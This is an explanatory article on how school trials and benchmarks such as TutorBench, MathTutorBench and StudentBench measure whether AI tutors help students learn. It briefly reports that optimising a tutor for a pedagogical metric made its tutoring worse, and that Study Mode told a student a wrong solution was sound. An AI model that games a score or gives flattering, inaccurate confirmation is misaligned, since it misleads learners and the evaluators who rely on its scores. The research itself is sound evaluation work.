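# School trials of AI tutors and benchmark scores as evidence of what deployed models do for learners

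## AI tutors, benchmark scores and randomised trials

An AI tutor is a product that uses a large language model (a program that generates text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) to help a student learn through dialogue. The student types a question or an attempted answer, and the product replies with a hint, an explanation or another question. The model is only one part of the product. The developer writes the model's standing instructions, designs the screen, and sets rules, such as a ban on giving away answers. Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023, was among the first AI tutors in US schools.

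Two kinds of evidence bear on whether an AI tutor is worth having: benchmark scores and randomised trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers run models on it and compare the scores, without measuring any student's learning. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign some students to use the tutor and later compare what the two groups know. A school or education ministry deciding whether to buy usually has plenty of benchmark scores and few trials. Scores often come out on the day a model is released, while a school trial can take a year or more. Stanford SCALE's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* points out that the tool may be different by the time the findings appear. Buyers therefore often have to judge from a model's benchmark scores whether their students would learn more with it.

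### Capability, tutoring quality and effect on learners

That question covers three separate things. Capability is what the model can do by itself, such as solving an equation or explaining photosynthesis correctly. Tutoring quality is how well the product built on the model responds to a student who is stuck: whether it finds the error, and whether it withholds the answer when that would help. The effect on learners is the difference between what students know after a school adopts the tutor and what they would have known without it.

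A model that can solve every problem in the textbook may still tutor poorly if it simply gives students the solutions. Even an excellent AI tutor does not help a student who never uses it, and it may have no net benefit if it replaces a lesson that worked just as well. The effect on learners therefore depends on the students, the timetable, the teachers and whatever the tutor replaced, as well as on the software.

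The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), the work of 30 experts from computer science, economics and other fields, makes similar distinctions between four levels of evaluation. At the first level, engineers check the system's outputs against a set of ideal exchanges. Tests of capability and tutoring quality both belong here. The second and third levels cover whether people keep using the product and whether it changes what they think and do. Only the fourth covers outcomes such as verified learning. According to the playbook, no single lower-level metric can reliably predict long-term outcomes, though a combination of several might serve as a stand-in. It suggests combining measures of use and behaviour, and leaves out the underlying system's scores. This is expert judgement, not an experimental result, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants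 to buy a product on the basis of benchmark scores alone.

### Why a trial needs a comparison group

Suppose a school gives an AI tutor to 100 twelve-year-olds, and their average score on a maths test rises from 50 points in September to 58 in June. Some of that 8-point gain would have happened without the tutor, because twelve-year-olds learn some maths in any school year. If the average for 100 similar students without the tutor rose from 50 to 56, the tutor added 2 points, a quarter of the gain.

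The comparison is valid only if the two groups are similar. If the school had given the tutor to the classes of teachers who volunteered, those students might have scored 58 without it, since a teacher keen enough to volunteer may also teach better. Matching the groups on their September scores would not remove that problem, but drawing lots does. As Kraft (2020) explains in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, random assignment eliminates systematic differences between the groups, so researchers can attribute later differences to the intervention. This holds even for traits that nobody thought to measure, such as motivation or help at home. Chance differences remain, and they shrink as the number of separately drawn units grows. They are therefore a serious limitation when researchers draw whole classes or schools instead of students, because there are fewer units. Where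 drawing lots is impossible, researchers can run a quasi-experiment, in which they choose a comparison group that resembles the treated one and adjust for the differences they can see. The reliability of the result depends on how well the groups match.

Two points on one school's test mean little to anyone outside the school. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores among students:

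effect size = (average with the tutor − average without it) ÷ SD

If the SD in the example is 20 points, the effect is (58 − 56) ÷ 20, or 0.10 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

The size of an effect in SDs depends on which group's SD is used. Kraft's example is a trial by P. J. Cook and colleagues of intensive maths tutoring by human tutors in Chicago high schools. The effect of receiving tutoring was 0.23 SD when measured against the spread of scores in the trial's own comparison group, but the same gain was 0.19 SD against the wider national spread. The effect in any trial confined to students of similar attainment, as in a remedial class, can look larger for the same reason.

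### How large effects usually are

Hopes for AI tutors often go back to 1984, when the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported a much larger effect, with tutored students outperforming students in ordinary classes by 2 SD. Technologists, including Khan Academy's founder Sal Khan, have cited this result ever since. It came from small experiments in which children studied probability or cartography for three or four weeks and were then tested on that material. Kraft notes that the effect is 8 to 20 times larger than the effects of daily, year-long tutoring on standardised maths tests.

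Later trials of tutoring by people show an average effect of about 0.3 SD (0.29 in an analysis of 96 randomised trials cited by Loeb and Robinson in *Tutoring*). Large programmes may have smaller effects. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, pooled 265 trials and found an average of 0.42 SD. Among the trials closest to what US districts were planning, the average was 0.21 SD for programmes with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, give a usual range of 0.05 to 0.20 SD for maths practice software without conversational AI. That range is arguably the fairer comparison for an AI tutor, because a school is likely to buy one instead of such software or in addition to it.

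Kraft collected 1,942 effects on standardised tests from 747 randomised trials in education and found a median of 0.10 SD. He proposes calling effects under 0.05 SD small and those of 0.20 SD or more large. Many researchers still call 0.2 SD "small", following a convention that the statistician Jacob Cohen based on a handful of laboratory studies, mostly of undergraduates. In Kraft's data, the median was 0.24 SD in trials with 100 students or fewer and 0.03 SD in trials with more than 2,000, and narrow tests gave larger effects than broad ones. An effect of 0.10 SD on a broad test in a large trial is therefore a good result, while an effect of 0.30 SD among 60 students, on a test of exactly what the software covered, is much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

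Press releases often convert such figures into months or years of learning. The conversion divides the effect by students' typical yearly gain, which shrinks as they get older. An effect of 0.10 SD equals a quarter of a year's learning if students typically gain 0.40 SD a year, but two years' learning if they gain 0.05 SD. When the typical gain is close to zero, the result becomes very large. RAND's *Research Rigor Is Undermined by Translating Into Years of Learning* (2019) gives the example of a 0.20 SD loss in 11th-grade reading, which one method converted into +37 years of learning and another into −276 years.

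More plausible conversions can do more harm, because people believe them. An investment fund converted the results of a RAND study into 122 extra days of learning a year, and used that to project a return of $8 billion to $20 billion on a $4 billion investment. The RAND researchers' method gave 25 days, at which the investment might at best break even, and they did not trust that figure either. They recommend using percentiles. Percentile gains need a stated starting point, because by Kraft's calculation 0.23 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to the 59th, but from the 10th only to the 15th.

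### The offer, the alternative and the test

Some students who get an AI tutor will ignore it, and others will change schools or leave the sessions. The intent-to-treat effect includes them all. It is the average difference between the students assigned to the tutor and those not assigned to it, whether or not they used it. Leaving out the non-users might seem fairer to the product, but it would undo the lottery, because the researchers would then be comparing the more diligent part of one group with the whole of the other. The intent-to-treat effect is also closer to what a ministry wants to know, since a ministry can offer a tutor to every student and cannot make every student use it. Kraft and colleagues prefer such estimates in their work on tutoring for much the same reason. The figure is smaller than the effect on those who take part: in the Chicago trial the offer of tutoring was worth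 0.13 SD, against 0.23 for receiving it. (Getting from the first number to the second takes extra assumptions.)

Business as usual is what the comparison group does instead, which is usually some other form of study. In the Khanmigo trial that Oreopoulos and Low ran in Tennessee, the comparison students stayed in their daily remedial maths sessions, where many practised on other software. A small effect there means that the tutor did slightly better than those alternatives, which is a harder test than doing better than no instruction. Some research on AI uses the easier test. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes a study in which nursing students spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI, while the comparison group had no study sessions. The first group scored higher, but this is almost no evidence about AI because that group also received more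 instruction.

It also matters whether a test is unaided, meaning that students take it without access to the AI. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, found that AI tools improved students' maths practice, programming and writing while they had access, but that results without the tools were mixed. One of the trials behind that finding, by Chen and colleagues, lasted a semester and involved 155 US university students in a discrete mathematics course. Early access to an AI tutor raised homework scores but had no significant effect on scores in exams taken without it.

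### How much evidence there is

Barshay counts 39 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) of AI in education, all of which report substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at a community college in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found impossible statistics, references to papers that do not exist, and many underlying studies that never measured how much AI added to learning. He also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on the subject specifically invited work on AI's benefits. A separate analysis, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, examined 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often than others. Pooling studies cannot correct for bad comparisons or unpublished failures, so the resulting average is still wrong, even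 though it looks more precise than any of the individual studies.

The SCALE reviews, by contrast, include only studies whose design supports a causal conclusion. For the March 2026 review, Fesler and colleagues started from more than 800 papers and kept 20. None tested a tool for students to use themselves in US schools; the few that took place there studied tools for teachers and human tutors. For the November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues screened 868 newer papers and added 32, bringing the total to 52, of which 42 studied tools that students use. Most of the new studies took place in universities or other settings outside schools, and the review found no evidence yet on whether gains last.

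Five of the new student-facing studies come from US schools. Two were randomised, both of them brief. Heldreth and colleagues compared an interactive AI platform with a digital textbook among 58 high school students, and tested them again within a week. Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a single-class experiment with 6,997 middle school students, and the AI tutor produced no significant overall improvement on a later test.

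The other three are quasi-experiments. One traces how students' work on a maths platform changed after ChatGPT came out, and does not evaluate a tutor. The remaining two, both by Schechter and colleagues, followed sixth-graders who used a reading and writing tool called Coursemojo in their ordinary English lessons. Users scored higher on state tests in both studies, though in one a second reading test showed no significant difference. These two studies come closest to the decision a school faces, but neither assigned the tool at random. Walker and colleagues stopped collecting papers at the end of June 2026, so their count does not include the two-year Khanmigo trial, which Oreopoulos and Low published in August.

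## What benchmarks measure in an AI tutor

School trials of AI tutors are still so rare that most published evidence about these products comes from benchmarks or from people rating conversations. Some benchmarks test only whether the model knows the subject, while pedagogy benchmarks score the quality of its tutoring replies. Evaluations are closer to teaching when educators hold whole conversations with a model and judge how well it tutored, or when researchers have a second language model play the student.

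The main worry with all of these benchmarks is construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure. A written exam on the rules of the road may be a valid test of knowing those rules but a poor test of driving. Similarly, a benchmark can rank models correctly on a real skill and still mislead a school if that skill is not the one that helps students.

### Knowing the subject

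The simplest benchmarks are exams. GSM8k is a widely used set of school maths word problems, each with a single number as its answer. The model writes out a solution, a program compares its final number with the right one, and the score is the percentage correct. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of test saturated, because leading models already get nearly everything right, and contaminated, because many of them probably had the problems in their training data.

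Knowledge of the subject still matters, because a tutor that makes mistakes can talk a student out of a correct answer. A Khan Academy benchmark comes closer to testing for this risk by having the model judge whether a student's maths is right. Google's education-focused LearnLM team ran it on five models for *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). The best overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly judged 93.1% of right answers but only 80.1% of wrong ones.

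An average like this does not distinguish a model that always fails on a few kinds of problem from one that occasionally fails on any kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this difference with tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts are grouped into families of four, each with an original and three close variants. On a single try, the top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated runs and all the variants. The most consistent was GPT-6.2 Astra at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some weaker models fell below 20%.

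These error rates do not carry over to homework, since the researchers kept only prompts whose original versions at least one of five models had answered incorrectly. Even if a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, a student who asks 20 questions has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. In practice the errors cluster. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual problems than with text. That is a concern for any tutor that reads photos of handwritten work.

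### TutorBench: marking one reply against a rubric

Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, compiled 1,490 items in six high-school science and maths subjects. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. In each item the model receives a student's question or attempt, which includes an image in 828 cases. It must re-explain something the student did not follow, assess a wrong solution, or give a hint to a student who is stuck. Each item ends after the model's first reply.

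Subject experts wrote a separate rubric for every item, with between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria. Critical criteria carry a weight of 5 and minor ones a weight of 1, while some serious faults carry −5. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score for the item is then:

item score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights

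A model's overall score is its average across all the items.

Srinivasa and colleagues print one statistics item with a model's reply. In a class of 30, five students study for 3 hours a week, ten for 5 hours, eight for 7, three for 9 and four for 12. A student gets stuck partway through calculating the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the hours. The model was instructed to give a hint without revealing the full answer, which is a mean of about 6.53 hours and an SD of 2.74. Its reply contains the steps for finding the mean (multiply hours by students for each of the five groups, add the products and divide by 30), a question about whether the student has included the 9-hour and 12-hour groups, and the formula for the variance, which is the square of the SD.

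Three of the criteria appear with the item:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the final answer, 2.74 | −5 | No, so there is no penalty |
| Uses clear formatting or structure | 1 | Probably, as it has numbered steps |
| Explains that the square root of the variance gives the SD in the original units | 5 | No |

On these criteria, the reply scores 1 ÷ 6, or 17%. A reply that explained the square root and then gave away the answer would score (1 + 5 − 5) ÷ 6, also 17%. Few teachers would call those two replies equally good. The student also seems to have still been working on the mean, so a tutor might reasonably leave the square root until it came up. TutorBench doesn't allow for that, because the model gets only one turn.

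The same problem affected Study Mode, a version of ChatGPT whose instructions OpenAI wrote with teachers to encourage deeper learning. When Srinivasa and colleagues tested it, it scored 46.9%, against 55.3% for GPT-5, the underlying model, without those instructions. Study Mode often explained one part and then asked the student a question, so it lost marks for everything it had not yet covered. The researchers accept that their benchmark does not suit partial replies, and they left Study Mode off the main ranking. They also found real faults, including one case where it told a student that a wrong solution was sound. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects worse tutoring, but the score alone cannot show how much.

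Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard has newer results. These are some of the scores listed on 25 November 2026:

| Model | Score (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 68.55 | ±0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 56.62 | ±1.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 55.65 | ±1.11 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 55.33 | ±1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with maximum thinking | 53.68 | ±1.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.99 | ±1.06 |
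| GPT-4o | 36.12 | ±0.96 |

The 55% average depends heavily on how hard the researchers made the set, because they ran the candidate items on five models and kept only those on which at least three scored below 50%. It does not measure the share of ordinary tutoring that a model does well. The differences between models are more useful to a buyer, and newer models do not always score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scores below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than the margin of error. The list also has none of the flagship models from late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so a school choosing a product today may find no score for the product's underlying model.

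### MathTutorBench: comparing the model with a teacher

The benchmark by Macina and colleagues has seven tasks. Five cover skills such as solving a problem or locating the first mistake in a student's solution. The other two test tutoring itself. In these, the model reads a maths problem and a conversation in which a student has gone wrong, then writes the teacher's next message. A small language model scores both that message and the one a human teacher actually wrote, without a rubric for each item. The win rate is the share of items on which the model's message gets the higher score, so 50% would put the model level with the teachers.

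The researchers trained this grader on pairs of replies, rewarding it for preferring questions and hints to replies that give away part of the solution. They tested it on 482 examples in which an expert had improved a novice teacher's message. The grader preferred the expert's version 84% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. General-purpose language models that were only prompted to act as judges preferred it less than 70% of the time.

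The results suggest that solving ability is a poor guide to tutoring quality. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model built for mathematics, solved 88% of the problems but had a win rate of 6%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B solved 60% and had a win rate of 64%. Google's LearnLM 1.5 Pro had the best solving score, 94%, and matched Llama's win rate, which counts against the trade-off between expertise and pedagogy that Macina and colleagues describe. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) similarly found, using a newer benchmark, that leading models excelled at tasks with a checkable solution but struggled to apply principles of teaching.

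GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt listed the behaviour the researchers wanted, such as asking guiding questions and not overwhelming the student. A benchmark score therefore measures a model with a particular prompt, and an AI tutor may run the same model with a very different prompt.

All these scores date from early 2025. The benchmark's public leaderboard, *A Benchmark for Measuring Open-ended Pedagogical Capabilities of LLM Tutors*, still lists the same eight models, so anyone who wants a score for a current model would have to run the published code.

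### Can the graders be trusted?

Automatic grading makes these benchmarks easy to repeat. TutorBench compared its automatic judge with human experts on 250 items and reports agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with one another at 0.75. The judge probably did well partly because most of the criteria are explicit and objective, such as whether a reply contains the number 2.74.

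Broader judgements are harder to make. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) introduced MRBench, in which people labelled replies from seven language models on eight dimensions, including whether a reply gives away the answer and whether the student can act on it. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025) describes a 2025 competition in which teams built programs to assign one of three labels on each of four of those dimensions. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this work that automatic assessment is still imperfect and that language models do not reproduce human labels on every dimension.

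Human raters do not always agree when they judge tutoring conversations. In *PATS* (2026), a study of tutors that adapt to a student's personality, educators compared 200 pairs of simulated conversations. Their agreement was below 0.2 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three language models judging the conversations agreed with each other more, at 0.35 to 0.41, but that may only reflect shared preferences. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tutoring, agreement between human annotators averaged 0.05 lower for conversations than for single replies. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that annotators disagreed about when in a conversation the problem began.

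A grader can also apply poor criteria perfectly. The pedagogy score in *StudentBench* (2026) uses six fixed rules to credit a transcript for each desirable element that appears at least once. *StudentBench* acknowledges that this favours longer sessions and wordier AI tutors. Asking the student to explain a step earns the same credit whether or not it comes at the right moment.

### Experts who rate whole conversations

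Google's LearnLM team tried to overcome the limits of single replies by running an "arena", in which people compare two models without knowing which is which. In the 2025 round, 189 educators played students in 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal and a persona. They talked to one model and then another, producing 1,333 match-ups. A separate group of 206 experts read the transcripts and judged which model had tutored better, with about three experts per match-up.

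Excluding ties, the experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of its match-ups against models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was testing its own product, though the blinding gives some protection against bias. *LearnLM* (2024) reports an earlier round by the same team, in which a Google model also came out ahead.

The educators who had played the students rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally on helping them reach their learning goal, but the experts who only read the same conversations put Gemini clearly first. One participant would have loved ChatGPT-4o "as a lazy student" but thought it was no good as a tutor. The LearnLM team attributes the disagreement to a tension between what students find helpful and what is sound teaching. That is plausible, since participants often complained that the other models simply gave them the solutions. But neither group was trying to learn the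 material. The experts may have recognised better teaching, or they may have rewarded a style that teachers admire and real teenagers would abandon.

### Language models in the part of the student

Educators' time is expensive, so some researchers use a language model as the student. *TutorMoments* (2026), from the Seattle non-profit AI research institute Ai2, starts from 462 transcripts of real maths tutoring in US grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked the moments at which the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and pushing the student to reason harder. The researchers cut the transcript at such a moment, and the model being tested tutors for the next five turns, with a second model as the student. A third program checks whether the tutor did what most of the teachers thought it should do at that moment.

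The seven models tended to help too much when the prompt simply told them to tutor well. All of them scored higher when the prompt spelled out the trade-off. Those scores exceeded the human tutors' scores of 0.458 for giving support when the student needed it and 0.182 for pushing when the student was ready. Ai2 warns against concluding that AI tutors beat human ones, because the teachers had specifically looked for moments where the human tutors could have done better.

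Other simulations build the student from a description. In *DeepTutor* (2026), whose benchmark is also called TutorBench, each simulated learner has a background, a purpose and a list of topics that they know well, partly or not at all. Human reviewers check that the profile is plausible. It matters more that the simulated learner reacts to a hint as a real one would, but this is much harder to check. Studies that Adak and colleagues review found that teachers noticed unrealistic attentiveness, language and emotion in simulated students, and that these students differed from real ones in their errors and in how they learned.

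Such faults tend to make the tutor look better than it is. The model playing the student may already be able to solve the problem and only imitate confusion, so almost any hint seems to work. The judge may also share the simulated student's quirks and reward a tutor for exploiting them. Adak and colleagues argue that a simulated student good enough for ranking problems by difficulty may be useless for testing a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

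### The case for benchmarks, and what they leave out

The people who build these benchmarks mostly make modest claims for them. Macina and colleagues say that their benchmark is not meant to replace studies of learning, but could help researchers decide which models to study with students. They argue this partly because such studies are slow and expensive and have strict ethical and privacy requirements. Human ratings cover only the models that existed when the ratings were made. The LearnLM team says that understanding the long-term effect on students will take randomised trials, but expects arenas to remain essential for comparing and improving models quickly. Srinivasa and colleagues value an automatic judge because it avoids the need for human markers with every new release.

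A benchmark score shows how a particular version of a model performed on fixed inputs. Other researchers can repeat the test if they keep the same prompt and grader, and they can run any number of models on the same items. The TutorBench leaderboard compares 27 model configurations, which no school trial could do. A benchmark can also expose a model that gives away answers or misreads handwriting before any child uses it.

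Every benchmark item begins after somebody has asked for help, whereas a real student may never open the tutor, or may ask only for the answer. Items also leave out the class, with a teacher who decides when to use the software and classmates who may be quicker to ask than an AI. They omit the interface too, as Srinivasa and colleagues point out. The score compares a model with other models, or at most with a teacher's messages, rather than with the lesson or software that a school would otherwise use. Because the item ends with the tutor's reply or a short exchange, no student later takes a test without help. Scores might still predict learning gains, but only results from real students can show whether they do.

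Adak and colleagues warn that when developers train a tutor to score well on a measure, its score can rise without the tutor helping students learn more. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a case in which optimising a pedagogical metric made a model's tutoring worse.

### How often researchers have tested tutoring on people

Adak and colleagues also audited 88 studies of tutors built on language models, covering work up to the end of August 2026. They separated the stages of tutoring, such as estimating what the student knows and choosing how to respond, and recorded the strongest evidence in each study. Seventy-six studies (86.4%) had at least evidence about the quality of the tutoring, such as ratings of replies. Only 27 (30.7%) showed an effect on what happened next in the task or conversation. Ten (11.4%) measured learning in human students, and one tested whether learning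 lasted or transferred to new material.

Studies seldom test the stages together. Sixty-two studies included an explicit teaching strategy, and 10 of those measured human learning. Only 20 studies estimated what the learner knew or needed, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose a later response. Nine studies combined such an estimate, a response based on it, an explicit strategy and some outcome for the learner or the task, though that outcome did not have to be learning.

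Adak and colleagues caution that these are not failure rates. The 88 studies are not a representative sample, and a paper about an automatic grader, for example, may not have been designed to show that anyone learned. The gap remains among the 34 studies that reported an outcome for the learner or the task. Ten measured human learning, and the other 24 reported only results such as whether the student completed the exercise or how the conversation went.

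## Experiments that randomise individual students or sessions

The quickest way to find out whether students learn from an AI tutor is to randomise individual students. A few schools can then supply hundreds of separately assigned students, which keeps chance differences between the groups small, and the experiment can be over in an hour or a few weeks. Some researchers also randomise each tutoring session, so the same student may get help from the AI on Monday and from a person on Thursday.

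The results of these experiments range from very large gains to harm. Much of this variation depends on what the comparison students were doing and whether students could use the AI during the test.

### Scores with the AI and scores without it

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise maths with their usual books and notes, an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, or a guarded version of the same model. The guarded version's prompt contained the solution to each problem, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam on the same material without AI.

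| Version of GPT-4 | Practice grades, with the AI | Exam grades, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The percentages compare each group's average grade with that of the students who never had AI. A school that saw only the practice grades would conclude that both versions work, but on the exam, the students who had used unrestricted GPT-4 did worse than those who had used no AI. The same students took both tests on the same topics, and only their access to the model changed. Much of the improvement in practice therefore came from GPT-4's help rather than from what the students had learned.

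The usual explanation is cognitive offloading, in which the tool does the work that would have taught the student something. Eedi, a British maths platform that has run two trials of its own, gives this explanation in *Launched*, for example. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a better model would not obviously remove this problem, since it would give students more correct answers to copy.

The guarded version avoided the harm, but its users learned no more than students with books and notes. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, say the reason is unclear but suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them the answers. Withholding answers, which pedagogy benchmarks reward, was not enough to produce a gain.

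### An AI tutor in place of a class

The most favourable result comes from a Harvard study of 194 students in an introductory physics course, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025). In one week, half the students attended a class where they worked through problems in groups with instructors on hand, while the other half covered the same material at home with an AI tutor. The following week the halves swapped. Students took a short test before and after each lesson. The median gain with the AI tutor was more than double the median gain in class. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class.

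The swap makes the design strong for its size. Every student had both kinds of lesson, so a difference in ability between the halves cannot explain the result. The comparison was also demanding, because active-learning classes usually teach physics better than lectures do.

The result is harder to extend beyond those two weeks. Students took each test right after the lesson, on what the lesson had covered, and nobody checked what they remembered a month later. The researchers had also written the AI lessons carefully, putting step-by-step solutions in the model's instructions so it would not have to work them out. Students using the AI could go at their own pace, which a class doesn't allow. A good worksheet used at home might have produced some of the same gain, but the experiment had no comparison group to measure how much.

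### AI tutors against human tutors

*StudentBench*, by researchers at the company Handshake AI, includes both pedagogy scores and the largest experiment comparing AI tutors with human tutors. The researchers invited randomly chosen users of Handshake's platform, mostly aged 18 to 23, and analysed results from 2,383 of them. Each participant took a test modelled on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE. They then took a second test without help. Former GRE question writers wrote new questions for both tests, so the models could not have been trained on them.

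Students with an AI tutor improved by 0.58 percentage points less than students with a human tutor, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. The whole interval lay within 4.09 points of zero (0.25 SD of the gains), the researchers' threshold for counting the two as equivalent. They also found equivalence on the maths section alone, but could not establish it on the verbal section. Compared with the unrelated videos, AI tutoring added 6.15 points, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27.

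This is good evidence that a general-purpose model with simple instructions can teach willing young adults something they can use an hour later without the model, but weaker evidence of what a school would gain. The control group did no GRE work during that hour beyond a short review of their mistakes, which everyone did, so the 6.15 points include the benefit of any extra study. The researchers also left out incomplete and low-effort sessions. That makes sense for measuring how well a tutor teaches, but it removes the students who gave up, whom an intent-to-treat estimate would include.

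Two studies from Cambridge, both reported in early December 2026, favoured people over AI. *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Xinhua report reprinted by 东方财富网, describes one of them, which took place at a sixth-form college in England. Students aged 16 to 18 worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds. They were randomly assigned Khan Academy's AI tutor, one-to-one help from a teacher, or a search engine with its AI features turned off. Both the teacher and the AI tutor gave hints instead of answers.

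An analysis of 149 students' answers found that those with a teacher solved the most problems. They also reported the largest fall in difficulty between the two rounds. Students with the AI reported making more effort in the second round than those with a teacher. Afterwards, 19.2% of students with the AI felt stressed, compared with 5.8% with a teacher and 32% with the search engine. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to take on further challenges.

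Most of these outcomes are students' own ratings, because the project was mainly about behaviour. University of Cambridge's *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, lists effort, perseverance, resilience and challenge-seeking as its subjects. The number of problems solved within a 40-minute session is also more like the practice grades in Bastani's experiment than the unaided exam results. It suggests the teacher was more useful during the session, but does not show which group learned more. The researchers caution that the study covered only one school.

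The other study, announced in Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, found that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026), apparently about the same research, reports that one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The researchers called the evidence base "lacking" for AI tutors, which the British government plans to provide for disadvantaged students.

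### Eedi's first trial: a lottery for every session

Schools use the Eedi platform to set multiple-choice questions in maths lessons. Each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception, so a student's wrong answer shows what they have probably misunderstood. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial on this platform of LearnLM, a Google model trained further for teaching. The seven-week trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools.

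The researchers randomised students first, then individual chat sessions. They randomly assigned 91 students to receive written hints whenever they got the opening question of a unit wrong, and the other 74 to receive a live text chat instead. Each time one of those 74 students entered a chat, the session was randomly assigned either to a human tutor writing alone or to a tutor supervising messages drafted by LearnLM. The tutor read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. The screen looked the same in both cases.

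After the hint or chat, students tried the same question again. Those who still got it wrong had up to two attempts at a similar question, and then everyone moved on to the next unit.

| Students who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
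| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's advantage over a written hint shrinks from 27.6 percentage points on the repeated question to 10 points on the next unit, and human tutors' advantage shrinks from 25.8 points to 4.5. Success on a question that a student has just discussed with a tutor is weak evidence of learning, because the student has one fewer wrong option to choose from and has discussed the rest. The next unit is a better test because it covers a new topic and the student starts it without help. But the units build on one another, so the question is still close to what the student has just practised.

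LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit drew the most attention. The 95% credible interval, which most probably contains the true difference, runs from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. The estimated probability that LearnLM was better is 93.6%. That is suggestive for a trial with 74 tutored students, but a difference of zero also fits the data.

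Randomising by session made such a small trial informative because the same student met both kinds of tutor, so differences between students largely cancel out. But the trial can't show what a whole term with LearnLM would do, because no student had LearnLM in every session. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that tutors who picked up ideas from LearnLM's drafts may have used them when tutoring alone. That would have improved the human sessions and made the measured difference smaller.

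### What the supervisors changed

The human check matters more for interpreting the result. Supervisors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, and many of their edits only removed an emoji. They found no harmful content and five factual errors (0.14%). These figures alone don't show that the supervisors were barely needed.

The tutors' other edits suggest otherwise. The most common purpose, in 44.3% of cases, was to change the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor described students who had the right answer and wanted to leave while the model proposed to "dig a little deeper". Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone. An unsupervised LearnLM would have sent those messages as drafted, and some students might have stopped replying. A reader commenting on No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* argued that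 the trial had tested human tutoring with AI assistance, because only LearnLM's messages had the benefit of a second opinion. That seems right. The trial shows what a model and an experienced teacher can do together, but it is an uncertain guide to how the model would perform alone.

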